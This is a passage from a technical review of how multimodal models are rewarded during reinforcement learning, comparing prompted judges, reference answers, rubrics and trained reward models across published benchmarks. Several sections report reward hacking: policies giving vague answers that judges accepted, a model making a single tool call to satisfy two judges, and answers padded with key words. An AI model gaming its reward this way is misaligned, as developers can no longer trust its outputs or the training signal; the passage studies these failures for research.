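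The comparison between the open judge's two methods is much cleaner. Training on its overall scores achieved almost nothing. When the same judge answered yes-or-no questions instead, training on its labels cut invented objects by more than half. Answering a yes-or-no question requires very little instruction-following, so the result fits the claim that prompting depends heavily on that ability. It doesn't prove the claim, because splitting a long answer also makes each error easier to notice, and noticing errors is part of comprehension. Under either explanation, a developer whose judge fails at a complicated task may get better results by giving it a simpler version.

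A judge can evidently catch mistakes that it would make itself. In the main experiment, the share of the trained model's descriptions with invented objects fell to 10.5% over four rounds of labelling and training, below the 12.6% of the larger model that acted as judge. When a 12-billion-parameter model judged its own answers, training reduced the share in which human raters found hallucinations from 52.7% to 35.6%, compared with 45.9% for GPT-4V.

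This checking is slow because the judge has to answer a separate question about each claim in an answer. Generating and labelling the data for the 7B model took 48 hours on a machine with eight A100 processors, compared with 6 hours for training. The score also measures only errors, not useful content, so an answer can score well by making few claims. To counter this, Yu and colleagues dropped pairs in which the preferred answer was too short, until the average difference in length was under one word.

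### Giving the judge the answer

A reference answer simplifies the task further. *VisionThink* (2025) describes a judge that receives only the correct answer and the policy's answer, as text, and replies 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The researchers chose a text-only judge because they found language models more accurate at this and less prone to hallucinate than multimodal models, and because leaving out the image saves computation. They checked 1,000 verdicts and found no errors, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.3%.

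When the judge has a reference answer, it hardly needs to understand the image. In the rainfall example, it only has to recognise that "the drop came in 2022, by about 200 mm" matches a reference of "2022, 205 mm". But it needs instructions on what counts as a match. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two Chinese multimodal models, points out that "43" and "43.0" are the same answer to a maths problem but different answers when the task is to transcribe text. The reward system it describes therefore uses different judge prompts for different domains.

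Zhang and colleagues cite Seed1.5-VL as a system that makes its judge more reliable by comparing answers with "golden references". The Seed1.5-VL report confirms that the judge receives a reference answer during reinforcement learning, but the team had also trained the judge on human rankings and synthetic preference data to say which of two answers is better. Its success therefore supports using references but doesn't show that judge training is unnecessary, and Zhang and colleagues saw a judge of this design improve noticeably once trained. Some references are known correct responses, but others are the best of several answers from an earlier version of the policy. In the second case, the judge checks whether the policy has improved on that version.

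### Rubrics as rewards

Rubrics offer a middle course for answers that are too long or too varied to match against a reference. Since 2025, researchers have used them to reward the reasoning that leads to an answer as well as the answer itself. In *AutoRubric* (2025), each problem has its own list of checkpoints that sound reasoning should pass, and a judge marks each one as met or not:

reward = checkpoints met / total checkpoints

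For the rainfall question, the checkpoints might be reading the yearly values correctly, computing the changes between years and picking the largest drop. An answer that misreads one bar but reasons correctly from there would get 2/3. Here too the judge works from text, because the checkpoints already contain what it would otherwise have to find in the image. The researchers add this reward to the usual one for a correct final answer.

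*Genesis* (2026) describes a variant with the same criteria for every problem. A text model, Qwen3-32B, scores the reasoning along three dimensions. One is whether each step follows from the previous ones, and another is whether neighbouring steps contradict each other or argue in a circle. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The reward is a weighted sum:

R = Σ βₘ rₘ

where rₘ is the score on criterion m and βₘ is its weight. The designer has to choose the weights, and nothing in the method guarantees that logical validity deserves, say, twice the weight of consistency.

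The best evidence that rubrics help an untrained judge comes from *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026). Giving Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B a rubric written for each question raised its average score on five preference benchmarks from 71.73 to 74.83, close to that of GPT-5.4, a much stronger commercial model. Using rubrics to filter a policy's training data raised the policy's average on three tests of diagrams, charts and visual reasoning by 1.55 points over the base model. These gains are useful but much smaller than the gain from splitting answers into claims in RLAIF-V, possibly because the judge was stronger to begin with.

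More criteria can also make a judge worse. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) describes training robot controllers in a simulator that generates video. Qwen3-VL, with no training as a judge, watches each video and decides whether the robot completed its task. Its prompt is a few lines long and contains no robot-specific criteria. Longer prompts with such criteria had made the judge too strict, so that it rejected successful attempts. This may be because the robot criteria were general, whereas the rubrics that helped in the previous study were specific to each question.

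As another safeguard against false rewards, the robot judge gives five verdicts on each video, and the attempt earns a reward only if at least four are "Success". If the judge calls a failed attempt a success 30% of the time, the chance of four or five such errors is 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵, or about 3%. An attempt that it correctly calls a success 90% of the time still earns the reward in about 92% of cases. Voting only reduces random errors, however. If the judge misreads a particular video 90% of the time, the vote will usually repeat the mistake.

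Scoring eight answers against a five-criterion rubric takes 40 judge calls per question if each criterion is checked separately. Putting all five criteria in one prompt reduces this to eight calls, but the judge may apply them inconsistently. With a large judge, even one call per answer can slow training. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qwen3-VL-235B rates how well each answer is grounded in the image. The researchers stored every verdict for reuse and ran up to eight calls at once to keep training about as fast as with a simple keyword check.

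### What developers report using

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's team used prompted judges in the model's general reinforcement learning stage. This training covered visual questions, captions, text recognition and document parsing, among other tasks. The team used rules wherever a program could check the answer. For more open tasks, it prompted Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct or the text model Qwen3 to score each answer against a reference. According to the report, these judges accepted valid answers that strict matching would have rejected for unusual wording. Qwen2.5-VL is a generation older than the model it helped train, so a judge that has a reference answer may not need to be as capable as the model it scores.

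The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describe a similar arrangement, though Qwen3 is a text-only model. Both setups add a separate reward model for tasks without a reference.

| Report | Judge with a reference | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* | Prompted; general visual tasks | Rules for format and checkable instructions |
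| *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* | Prompted; science, charts, long documents, visual questions, video | Rules for locating objects and transcribing text; reward model for open-ended answers |
| *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* | Prompted; answers that rules can't easily check | Rules for format; reward model where there is no correct answer on file |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | Prompted; varied text tasks | Rules; reward model trained on human preferences |
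| *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* | Trained on preference data | Rules and programs for checkable tasks |

For many questions, the GLM team's software first tries an exact or numerical match and uses a model as the judge only if that fails. The policy has to put its final answer between special markers, because the team found that language models often extracted answers wrongly from long or repetitive responses. The team also recommends testing each domain's reward code on typical outputs before using it.

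These precautions followed failures in pilot runs of more than 500 training steps, in which the policy learnt to answer a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a relativity question with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some judges accepted both. Neither answer contradicts its reference (7 and 0.99c), so a judge that checked only for contradictions would accept them. The absence of errors in VisionThink's 1,000 cases doesn't rule out this kind of failure, because training rewards a policy for exploiting gaps in the judge's prompt, which ordinary answers seldom do.

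Qwen3-VL's developers had a similar problem when they trained the model to call tools while reasoning about images. One judge checked the final answer, and another checked whether the model had interpreted the tools' output correctly and reasoned coherently. The model learned to make a single tool call, however hard the task, because that was enough to satisfy both judges. The judges may well have followed their prompts exactly, as neither criterion concerned effort. The developers fixed this by adding a third reward that compared the number of calls with a target Qwen2.5-VL-72B estimated from the task's complexity.

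Seed1.5-VL's safeguards would also suit prompted judges. The team runs each comparison in both orders. It hides the policy's reasoning from the judge to leave the policy free to try different ways of thinking. On tasks the judge scores, the team adds a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, to discourage the policy from exploiting the judge. It drops this penalty where a program checks the answer.

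### Who does the judging

References and rubrics make a judge more reliable partly because whoever writes them has already done some of the judging. *Rationale Matters* (2026), which is about training models to write rubrics, defines a rubric as transferable if an independent evaluator who receives it, along with the image, the question and both answers, can also reach the correct preference. The more transferable a rubric is, the less the result depends on the choice of evaluator and the more it depends on the rubric's author. If the author misread the image, a judge that follows the rubric perfectly will reward the wrong answers.

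Defenders can reply that this divides the work efficiently, because an expert or an expensive model can write one reference per question and a cheap judge can check every answer against it. That is a good argument, but it weakens the claim that prompting needs no data. Although prompting needs no preference pairs, someone still has to supply correct answers or checkpoints, and for specialised images such as medical scans that may cost as much as comparing answers.

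For many open-ended tasks, no single reference answer is enough. Suppose a reference description of the miniature train mentions the four red cars and the park but not the potted plants. If an answer mentions the plants, a judge that sees only text can't tell whether they are in the photograph. Giving the judge the photograph would solve that problem, but the verdict would again depend on how well the judge can interpret images.

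Researchers have tried to extend reference-based rewards to open-ended writing. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) describes a reward for text answers that contain key words from a reference in the right order, with a separate reward for style. When the researchers counted only the share of key words present, the policy learnt to write very long answers that mentioned as many key words as possible.

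Production practice supports the same conclusion. Keye-VL 1.5 and Qwen3 both use a prompted judge for tasks with reference answers and a separate reward model for tasks without them. The developers don't report testing a prompted judge on the tasks without references and finding it worse, and they may have preferred a reward model because it is faster. But they already had working prompted judges and chose not to rely on them for taste, tone and helpfulness, where being able to edit the criteria should matter most.

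## The case for training the reward model on preference data

Researchers who favour training begin their case with the open-ended tasks on which prompting looks weakest. They argue that if nobody can write a reference answer, developers should collect examples of people's choices and let a model learn the standard from them. They disagree about what the trained model should produce. Some train it to write a verdict, usually with reasons, while others replace its text output with a reward head that outputs a number.

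### Judges that learn to write verdicts

LLaVA-Critic, the 2024 model that learnt much of its judging from GPT-4o, is an early example of the written kind, and is weak by later standards. *MR. Judge* (Pi, Bai and colleagues, 2025) lists its overall score on VL-RewardBench as 49.6%, about the same as random guessing. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, from the same family but without judge training, scores 29.6% in the same list. Judge training may well have helped, but LLaVA-Critic is still too inaccurate to use as a judge on these pairs.

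In *R1-Reward*, Zhang and colleagues turned to reinforcement learning, which rewards a judge for agreeing with people and not for sounding like GPT-4o. They assembled 200,000 preference pairs, about half of them from a human-labelled collection called MM-RLHF. Training then had two stages:

1. GPT-4o compared the answers in each pair and wrote out its reasoning, with up to three attempts to reach the labelled choice. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, learnt to imitate these texts, which taught it the format and the basic task.
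2. The judge practised on the hard pairs only, meaning those on which GPT-4o had needed at least two attempts or had failed all three. Each verdict earned a reward.

The reward formula for the second stage is:

reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

Each term on the right is 1 or 0. The result term is 1 if the verdict matches the label, the format term is 1 if the judge puts its reasoning and verdict inside the required tags, and the consistency term is 1 if the reasoning supports the verdict. Zhang and colleagues added the consistency term because the judge's reasoning sometimes favored the second answer while its verdict chose the first. Rewarding only the verdict had trained the judge to disregard its reasoning. When the format is right, a correct verdict earns 2 if the reasoning supports it and 1.5 if it doesn't, while a wrong verdict earns 0.5 in either case.

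An untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B does the consistency check, so a method meant to avoid the shortcomings of prompting uses a prompted judge for part of its reward. This is reasonable because deciding whether a paragraph supports "1" or "2" is far easier than deciding which answer about an image is better.

Reinforcement learning on two-way choices also tends to be unstable. Once the judge gets most pairs right, a batch may contain 255 correct verdicts and one wrong one. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the wrong verdict an advantage of about −16, which can dominate the update. Zhang and colleagues discard any advantage beyond ±3. They also cap the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities before it enters the loss. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 71.9% with both measures, 69.0% without the advantage filter and 67.4% without the cap. With the standard algorithm they started from,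 training collapsed and the model produced garbled text.

Imitation alone brought the judge to 64.8%, and reinforcement learning added another seven points. The second gain helps test the claim that prompting depends on instruction-following. The judge had already learnt the format by then, so unreadable verdicts are unlikely to explain most of that gain.

When Zhang and colleagues sampled 15 verdicts for each pair, at least one was right almost every time, which they took as a sign that the judge has the potential to classify every pair correctly. This is very weak evidence, because there are only two possible verdicts and 15 coin tosses would include the right one for 99.997% of pairs. Taking the majority of the 15 verdicts is a more meaningful test, and it raised accuracy to 76.5%.

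### Training data without new human labels

People have compared far fewer pairs of answers about images than pairs of text answers, and collecting more is expensive. Pi and colleagues instead create comparisons from existing datasets of images, questions and answers. They treat each existing answer as the best one and prompt a multimodal model to write worse versions. The model picks a likely type of error from a list (misreading the image, leaving out important information, faulty reasoning or false background knowledge) and rewrites the answer to include it. In the miniature train example, it might change four red cars to six. The original answer only has to be better than the altered versions. The judge sees between two and four answers in shuffled order and has to choose the best.

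The judge learns to reason by imitating a text-only model. That model can't see the image, so it works from a written description. It also receives a hint about which answer is correct, but writes its reasoning as though it had no hint. Another model then removes any remaining mention of the hint. Because the judge learns from arguments written to support a known answer, its training is a poor basis for trusting the reasons it later gives for its verdicts.

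The next stage is reinforcement learning, with 90% of the reward for the right choice and 10% for the correct format. At first this stage made the format worse, because the judge began to repeat itself or never finished its reasoning. Pi and colleagues fixed this by giving no reward to any response above a length limit.

The 7B version of MR. Judge scored 75.5% overall on VL-RewardBench, almost ten points above GPT-4o. Its advantage came from the general and hallucination questions. On the reasoning questions it scored 61.4%, well below GPT-4o's 70.5%. The comparison has no score for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL model that the judge started from, so it doesn't show how much the training added. How much data the method needs is also unclear, because Pi and colleagues put the size of their dataset at about 8,000 examples in one place and about 84,000 in another. They also used the judge to choose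 the best of four answers to MM-Vet questions, which raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B from 64.0 to 67.8 and that of a weaker 2B model from 52.3 to 60.0.

Wang and colleagues solve the shortage of data differently. Their method, *MSRL*, teaches judging mostly on text, where labelled comparisons are plentiful, and brings in images later:

1. The model imitates 40,000 written explanations of text preferences, then does reinforcement learning on 400,000 text comparisons. The parts of the model that process images stay frozen.
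2. It practises on 20,000 multimodal comparisons in which a caption written by GPT-5 replaces each image or video. The researchers then collect reasoning that the model wrote with the help of captions and train it to reproduce the caption and the reasoning from the image itself.
3. It does reinforcement learning on 20,000 comparisons with the original images and videos.

With InternVL3.5-8B as the starting model, this raised the macro average on VL-RewardBench from 52.7% to 75.9%. A judge trained only on the multimodal preference data scored 66.6%. Leaving out only the text stage lowered the score to 68.8%, and leaving out only the last stage lowered it to 72.6%.

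The text stage left the image-processing parts frozen, so it is unlikely to have improved the judge's perception of images much. A good deal of what the untrained model lacked was therefore probably skill at comparing two answers. That skill includes applying stated criteria, which is part of instruction-following, but it also includes checking whether an argument holds, and the experiment can't separate the two. The text stage also taught the model to write structured reasoning, so leaving the stage out removed that training too.

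### Training on several judging tasks at once

A judge trained on one kind of task may be useless for another. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained a single judge on six tasks together, all of which involved judging images rather than answers about images. Two tasks concerned whether an image matches a text, one concerned safety, and three concerned the naturalness, rationality and technical quality of generated images. Starting from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, they fine-tuned one version to output the human label directly and used reinforcement learning to train another, MT-RL-Judge, which wrote its reasoning before giving a judgement.

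On the training tasks, the two versions did about equally well, and both beat the untrained model. During training, they had seen one image at a time and answered yes or no. The researchers then tested them in a different format with MJ-Bench, which required them to choose the better of two images. The figures are macro-F1 scores, which average performance over both classes.

| Judge | Text match, one image (SeeTRUE) | Text match, two images | Safety, one image (UnsafeBench) | Safety, two images |
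|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 80.0 | 59.4 | 72.8 | 73.1 |
| Fine-tuned on all tasks | 82.3 | 55.8 | 89.5 | 49.4 |
| MT-RL-Judge | 83.7 | 60.6 | 85.2 | 82.2 |

The fine-tuned judge had the best safety score in the familiar format but the worst in the new one, where it scored far below the model it started from. Fine-tuning had improved its performance on the task but made it worse at following an unfamiliar instruction about the same task, which weakens the case for judge training as a remedy for poor instruction-following.

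MT-RL-Judge avoided the collapse, although on text matching with two images it beat the untrained model by only about one point. Wu and colleagues say this is because reinforcement learning taught it the logic of judging instead of surface patterns. They may be right, but MT-RL-Judge also reasoned before answering, while the fine-tuned judge had learnt to answer directly, so the reasoning could explain part of the difference.

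The gain from training on the safety task also needs to be compared with what the best prompts can achieve. Pan and colleagues' optimised prompts brought large gains on UnsafeBench using no more than 200 labelled examples, whereas Wu and colleagues used 7,298 training examples for that task. The judges, test images and measures all differ, so we can't rank the two methods from these results. Still, a clear written definition of "unsafe" may give a model much of what it gained from training.

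### Reading a number from a reward head

The other group of researchers drops written verdicts. IXC-2.5-Reward, a 7B model from 2025, has a reward head and was trained on more than a million preference samples. It scores 65.8% overall on VL-RewardBench, level with GPT-4o. Several papers also report a score of 84.7% on the general questions, but Pi and colleagues warn that this figure came from an outdated script that mixed up parts of the general and hallucination categories.

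The main advantage of a reward head is speed. To score eight answers, the model processes each answer once and generates no text. In the *BaseReward* experiments by Zhang and colleagues, R1-Reward had to compare all 56 ordered pairs for the same task and write out its reasoning for each. Assuming 300 tokens per comparison, that is 16,800 tokens per training question. Zhang and colleagues report that much of the training time with R1-Reward was spent waiting for rewards.

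The head is tiny, but its design seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues began with a single linear layer, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's final internal state. This head scored 71.2% overall on VL-RewardBench. Adding a second linear layer barely changed the score (71.7%), as expected, because two linear layers in a row can compute only what one can. Placing a nonlinear function called SiLU between them raised accuracy to 76.5%. Three layers scored 71.4%, four 69.1% and five 73.5%. This uneven pattern suggests that chance accounts for some of the differences.

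The final model uses the two-layer head with SiLU and was trained on seven datasets, some of which contain no images. Text-only data was surprisingly useful for judging answers about images, mainly on safety and mathematics. The datasets had very different effects. A reward head trained only on RLAIF-V pairs got 92.4% of the hallucination pairs right but only 55.4% of the reasoning pairs. None of the datasets made the model good at judging code.

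BaseReward reached 82.2% overall on VL-RewardBench and an Acc+ of 80.4% on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench, compared with 71.9% and 54.3% for R1-Reward. R1-Reward scored higher on Multimodal RewardBench, at 82.2% to BaseReward's 72.8%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of coding data.

The two papers report very different scores for a plain reward head. *R1-Reward* trained one as a baseline, and it scored 56.4% overall on VL-RewardBench. *BaseReward* used the same starting model and nominally the same 200,000 pairs, and even its worst head scored 69.1%. The design of the head can't explain such a gap, so the cause is probably the training settings. R1-Reward's lead of more than 15 points over the reward head therefore came largely from a weak baseline. The same caution applies to prompted judges, which are usually baselines in these comparisons too.

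### The same model, prompted and trained

*BaseReward* also compares the methods most directly. Zhang and colleagues applied each method to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and used the same preference pairs for every method that needed training. The prompted judge and its trained counterpart follow the design of Seed1.5-VL, in which the judge outputs only "1" or "2". The figures are averages that weight each benchmark's categories equally.

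| Method | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 64.4 | 53.1 |
| Trained judge, verdict only | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| Trained judge with reasoning, imitation only | 72.5 | 64.1 |
| R1-Reward (reasoning, then reinforcement learning) | 82.2 | 71.4 |
| Written critique plus reward head | 63.9 | 62.8 |
| Reward head | 64.5 | 75.6 |

Training the prompted judge improved it by 20 points on VL-RewardBench but by 5 on Multimodal RewardBench. The reward head scored highest on one benchmark and about the same as the prompted judge on the other. In the breakdown of these differences by category, the first four categories come from Multimodal RewardBench and the rest from VL-RewardBench.

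| Category | Prompted | Trained, verdict only | R1-Reward | Reward head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and bias | 77.6 | 75.3 | 99.6 | 42.9 |
| Coding | 59.6 | 55.5 | 79.6 | 49.3 |
| Mathematics | 65.9 | 76.1 | 83.1 | 78.5 |
| Visual question answering | 77.7 | 83.9 | 86.5 | 84.3 |
| General questions | 44.2 | 77.1 | 63.8 | 79.8 |
| Hallucination | 58.3 | 77.2 | 85.7 | 78.4 |
| Reasoning | 56.8 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 68.6 |

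Training the prompted judge helped by far the most on general questions, where its accuracy rose from below chance to 77.1%. Accuracy rose by about 6 points on visual question answering, where the untrained model already did well, and fell slightly on safety and coding.

The reward head's low average on Multimodal RewardBench is mostly due to the safety and bias category, where it did worse than guessing. Without that category, its average would be 68.1%, compared with 62.2% for the prompted judge. The same model scored 77.6% on safety when prompted, so the model already contained a good deal of knowledge about safety that the head had not learnt to use. Zhang and colleagues suggest that judges which write text draw on knowledge already in the model, and that a reward head can catch up with suitable data. Their later results support this for safety, where training on one text-only collection,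 Tulu-3, gave 94.7%. The suggestion is less convincing for coding, where BaseReward still scored only 50.3% after training on all seven datasets, and the judge with reasoning was no better than the prompted one until reinforcement learning raised its score from 57.4% to 79.6%.

Reasoning did not always help. After imitation training alone, the judge that reasoned scored 9 points lower on VL-RewardBench than the one that only gave a verdict. One possible cause is that it had learnt from GPT-4o's explanations, and GPT-4o's verdicts match human judgments on only 49.1% of the general questions.

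The prompted judge improved after training on preference pairs, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a multimodal model still needs some training to adapt to reward modelling. That is a fair description of this model, but the improvement doesn't establish that poor instruction-following was the problem. Training on preference pairs teaches a judge the output format, the standards behind the labels and the tastes of the people who made them, all at once. It may also make the judge attend more closely to the image. Any of these could have produced the gain.

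The category scores narrow the possible explanations a little. The untrained judge was right on 77.7% of the visual question answering pairs, so at least that share of its verdicts there must have been readable. Widespread format failure therefore can't fully explain the gain from training, unless it was far more common on the general questions. A mismatch of standards fits the large gain on general questions better. The untrained judge may have followed its prompt faithfully and still preferred different answers from the labellers, because a short prompt can't describe everything that people like. Two controls would be useful. One is to train the same model on randomly chosen labels, which would teach it the format but nothing about which answer is better. The other is to optimise a prompt on the same pairs.

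### Small trained models against a large untrained one

All of these results for prompting come from one 7B model, but the case for prompting applies to capable models. Wang and colleagues give scores for a much stronger untrained judge, Google's Gemini-3-Pro. The next table compares it with the trained models on VL-RewardBench (the category scores and their macro average) and on Multimodal RewardBench. The last column averages four scores, as Wang and colleagues do (knowledge, safety, visual questions and everything else), so it is not comparable with the averages above.

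| Model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro, untrained | 54.6 | 78.9 | 86.7 | 73.4 | 91.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, untrained | 53.3 | 68.0 | 36.8 | 52.7 | 75.8 |
| MSRL, 8B | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 | 80.5 |
| MR. Judge, 7B | 68.7 | 83.2 | 61.4 | 71.1 | not reported |
| R1-Reward, 7B | 63.8 | 85.7 | 64.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
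| BaseReward, 7B | 68.6 | 92.2 | 81.8 | 80.9 | 75.8 |

The scores of 84.9 for R1-Reward and 75.8 for BaseReward are recalculated from the category scores in *BaseReward*. Wang and colleagues list R1-Reward at 80.0, just below MSRL, but they give it 58.8 on the group of remaining categories, while its published scores for those categories average 78.6.

On Multimodal RewardBench, Gemini-3-Pro scores more than six points higher than every trained model in the table, and BaseReward only matches the untrained InternVL3.5-8B. On VL-RewardBench, BaseReward and MSRL beat Gemini-3-Pro. MSRL's lead comes entirely from the general questions, where Gemini-3-Pro scores barely above chance. On the reasoning questions, Gemini-3-Pro beats all the trained models.

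This suggests that a more capable model helps more than judge training when one answer is right and the other wrong. When both answers are acceptable and the labels record what people liked, even a very capable model seems to need training or a far better prompt to predict those preferences. Untrained judges also differ widely. InternVL3.5-8B scored 36.8% on the reasoning questions, while Gemini-3-Pro scored 86.7%. Gemini-3-Pro is no longer the newest model of its kind, so the best prompted judges today may well score higher.

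Part of a trained model's score may also come from training data that resembles the test. MM-RLHF-Reward, an earlier model that writes a critique and then scores it with a reward head, gets 82% on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench but only 50.2% on VL-RewardBench. In *R1-Reward*, Zhang and colleagues attribute its strong result on the first benchmark to training data that closely matches that benchmark's distribution. Their own models also trained on MM-RLHF data, so their scores on that benchmark may be inflated for the same reason.

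### Opacity, cost and fixed standards

Supporters of written verdicts object that a developer who sees a score of 3.2 from BaseReward can't tell whether the model miscounted the train's cars or scores long descriptions higher. Pi and colleagues add that a judge that reasons is less likely to depend on superficial features such as length, which would make it harder for a policy to exploit. But their experiments measure accuracy and answer selection, so this remains a prediction.

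The best reply in favour of reward heads comes from experience with judges that write out their verdicts. R1-Reward's judge learnt to choose correctly while arguing for the opposite choice, until the researchers penalised the mismatch. The penalty makes the stated reasons agree with the verdict, but that doesn't show that the reasons caused the verdict.

Reward heads need far less computation than judges that write out their reasoning. Pi and colleagues list the long reasoning as their method's main limitation. Some techniques partly reduce the computation needed. MR. Judge can choose among up to four answers in one call, and reinforcement learning shortened R1-Reward's responses by about 15%. A judge that writes out its reasoning can also use extra computation to become more accurate. Taking the majority of ten verdicts raised MR. Judge's accuracy from 75.5% to 79.5%. Running a reward head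 again doesn't help because it gives the same score every time, but developers can average the scores of different reward models. Adding a second 7B model to BaseReward raised its accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 82.2% to 84.4% with about twice the computation, compared with ten times for MR. Judge's majority vote.

Training a reward model can be cheap once the preference data exists. R1-Reward, for example, took about 20 hours to train on four H800 processors. A developer who already has suitable preference pairs therefore has no good reason to reject a trained judge because of computing costs.

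Reward heads also have the advantage that the order of the answers can't affect the result, because the head scores each answer separately. Zhang and colleagues report in *BaseReward* that R1-Reward, a judge trained to write verdicts, is highly sensitive to both the order of the two answers and the design of the prompt. If so, that training did not remove the judge's dependence on the prompt.

The most serious weakness of a reward head is that a developer can't change its standards by editing a prompt. Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for a preference for long answers by dividing each score by the logarithm of the answer's length, but this didn't improve accuracy. Supporters reply that developers can add suitable data and retrain, as the gains on safety suggest. Retraining works best for standards that stay the same long enough to justify collecting the data.

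A trained judge still takes a prompt, so in principle a developer can edit its criteria. MR. Judge's prompt ranks harmlessness above accuracy and accuracy above detail, and Pi and colleagues say that users can change this ranking to suit new situations. But a judge trained on a single ranking may keep applying it after the prompt changes. Wu and colleagues' fine-tuned judge similarly failed when they asked it to compare two images instead of assessing one. High accuracy under the original prompt does not show that a judge will follow new criteria, so a developer who changes them needs new labelled pairs to check that the verdicts change accordingly.

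## How far a judge's reliability depends on following instructions

A developer who edits a judge's criteria relies on several abilities that all count as following instructions. The judge must return its verdict in a form the software can read, such as a digit when the prompt calls for one, not an essay. It must apply the stated criterion rather than its general impression of the answer, so it should not lower an accuracy score because the answer is dull. It often must also check whether the answer obeyed the user's instructions. For example, if a user asks the rainfall question and wants the answer in one sentence, the judge should notice if the answer runs to three.

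A judge can make that last mistake while trying to follow its prompt exactly, so it is not really disobedience. But it is easy to confuse with disobedience and distorts the reward just as much. Most measurements of these abilities come from text judges, but the most detailed study of criteria used images.

### Returning a readable verdict

Few papers report how often judges return verdicts that software can't read, but *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives some figures. The researchers showed text judges an instruction, an answer and a list of the instruction's separate requirements, called constraints. The judge had to label each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no" and return the labels in JSON, a format that programs can read. The researchers then reordered the constraints, laid them out differently or moved whole sections of the judging prompt, without changing its meaning,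 and counted how many labels changed. They calculated this rate twice, and the second time they also counted unreadable outputs as changes.

| Judge | Changed labels | Changed or unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.5% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 5.7% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 6.7% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 9.0% | 9.0% |
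| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 2.9% | 2.9% |

For Llama, the gap means that between 17% and 19% of the comparisons involved an unreadable output, depending on how the first column treats such cases. When the researchers reworded the answers instead of the prompt, counting unreadable outputs raised Llama's rate by less than 2 points. So Llama seems to have mostly kept to the format under the original prompt but broken it more often under equivalent prompts. A developer who tests a small judge on one prompt and then tidies up the layout may reintroduce unreadable outputs.

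These figures don't establish a trend with model size. The two open models are almost the same size, yet only one had trouble. Llama 3.2 dates from 2024 and Qwen3.5 from 2026, so better training is a more likely explanation than the extra billion parameters.

Longer outputs are also harder to format correctly. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked text judges for a verdict on each of 57 rules in one JSON reply. Gemma-4-31B, about ten times the size of Llama 3.2 3B, often got the JSON wrong, and the researchers added rewards for correct formatting when they trained it. Many image-judging prompts ask for only one digit or letter, which is far easier to produce, and constrained output can guarantee that format. If the claim that reliability depends on following instructions were only about producing readable verdicts,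 it would apply mainly to small, older judges and to very long forms.

### Applying one criterion at a time

Ordinary benchmarks can't test whether a judge applies the stated criterion, because they give each pair of answers a single label. A judge that always goes by its general impression can score well on them. In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) labelled each pair separately on several criteria and kept mainly the pairs where the criteria favoured different answers.

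The benchmark has 425 prompts with images and 1,425 criterion-level labels. Of these prompts, 299 are open-ended, such as captions and everyday questions about photographs. Their five criteria are completeness, visual grounding (referring to what is actually in the image), factuality, expressiveness and clarity. The other 126 are reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics, science and puzzles, and their criteria are grounding, logic, factuality, exploration of alternatives and conciseness. On average, a prompt has labels for about 3.3 of its five criteria.

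To remove easy cues, the researchers mostly kept pairs in which one answer was between 0.7 and 1.4 times as long as the other. For the reasoning problems, they kept a pair only if both final answers were right or both were wrong, so a judge couldn't succeed by solving the problem and picking the correct solution. Nine doctoral students in computer science then labelled the pairs, with three students per pair, considering one criterion at a time. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.72 on open-ended prompts and 0.81 on reasoning. The judges also considered one criterion per call.

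Three measures summarise the results:

- Pluralistic accuracy is the share of prompts on which the judge is right on every criterion.
- Trade-off sensitivity covers only prompts where the human labels conflict. It is the share of these on which the judge gives different verdicts for at least one pair of conflicting criteria, even if it has them the wrong way round.
- The conflict matching rate is the share of all conflicting pairs of criteria on which the judge gets both verdicts right.

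Given two descriptions of the miniature train, people prefer the longer one for completeness and expressiveness but the shorter one for factuality, so factuality conflicts with each of the other two criteria. A judge that prefers the longer description on all three criteria shows no sensitivity and matches neither conflict. A judge that prefers the longer one only for completeness shows sensitivity and matches one of the two conflicts. A judge that reverses all three human preferences also shows sensitivity but matches neither conflict.

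Trade-off sensitivity is the share of prompts with conflicting labels on which the judge does not choose the same answer for every criterion. A judge that chose at random on each of three criteria would choose the same answer for all three a quarter of the time, so its sensitivity would be 75%. The table gives results for the open-ended prompts, and its last row estimates the sensitivity of random choice with the benchmark's average number of criteria.

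| Judge | Average accuracy per criterion | Right on every criterion | Trade-off sensitivity | Conflicts matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.67% | 32.78% | 64.56% | 43.11% |
| GPT-4o | 69.57% | 31.44% | 66.02% | 44.91% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 67.37% | 31.77% | 64.08% | 42.32% |
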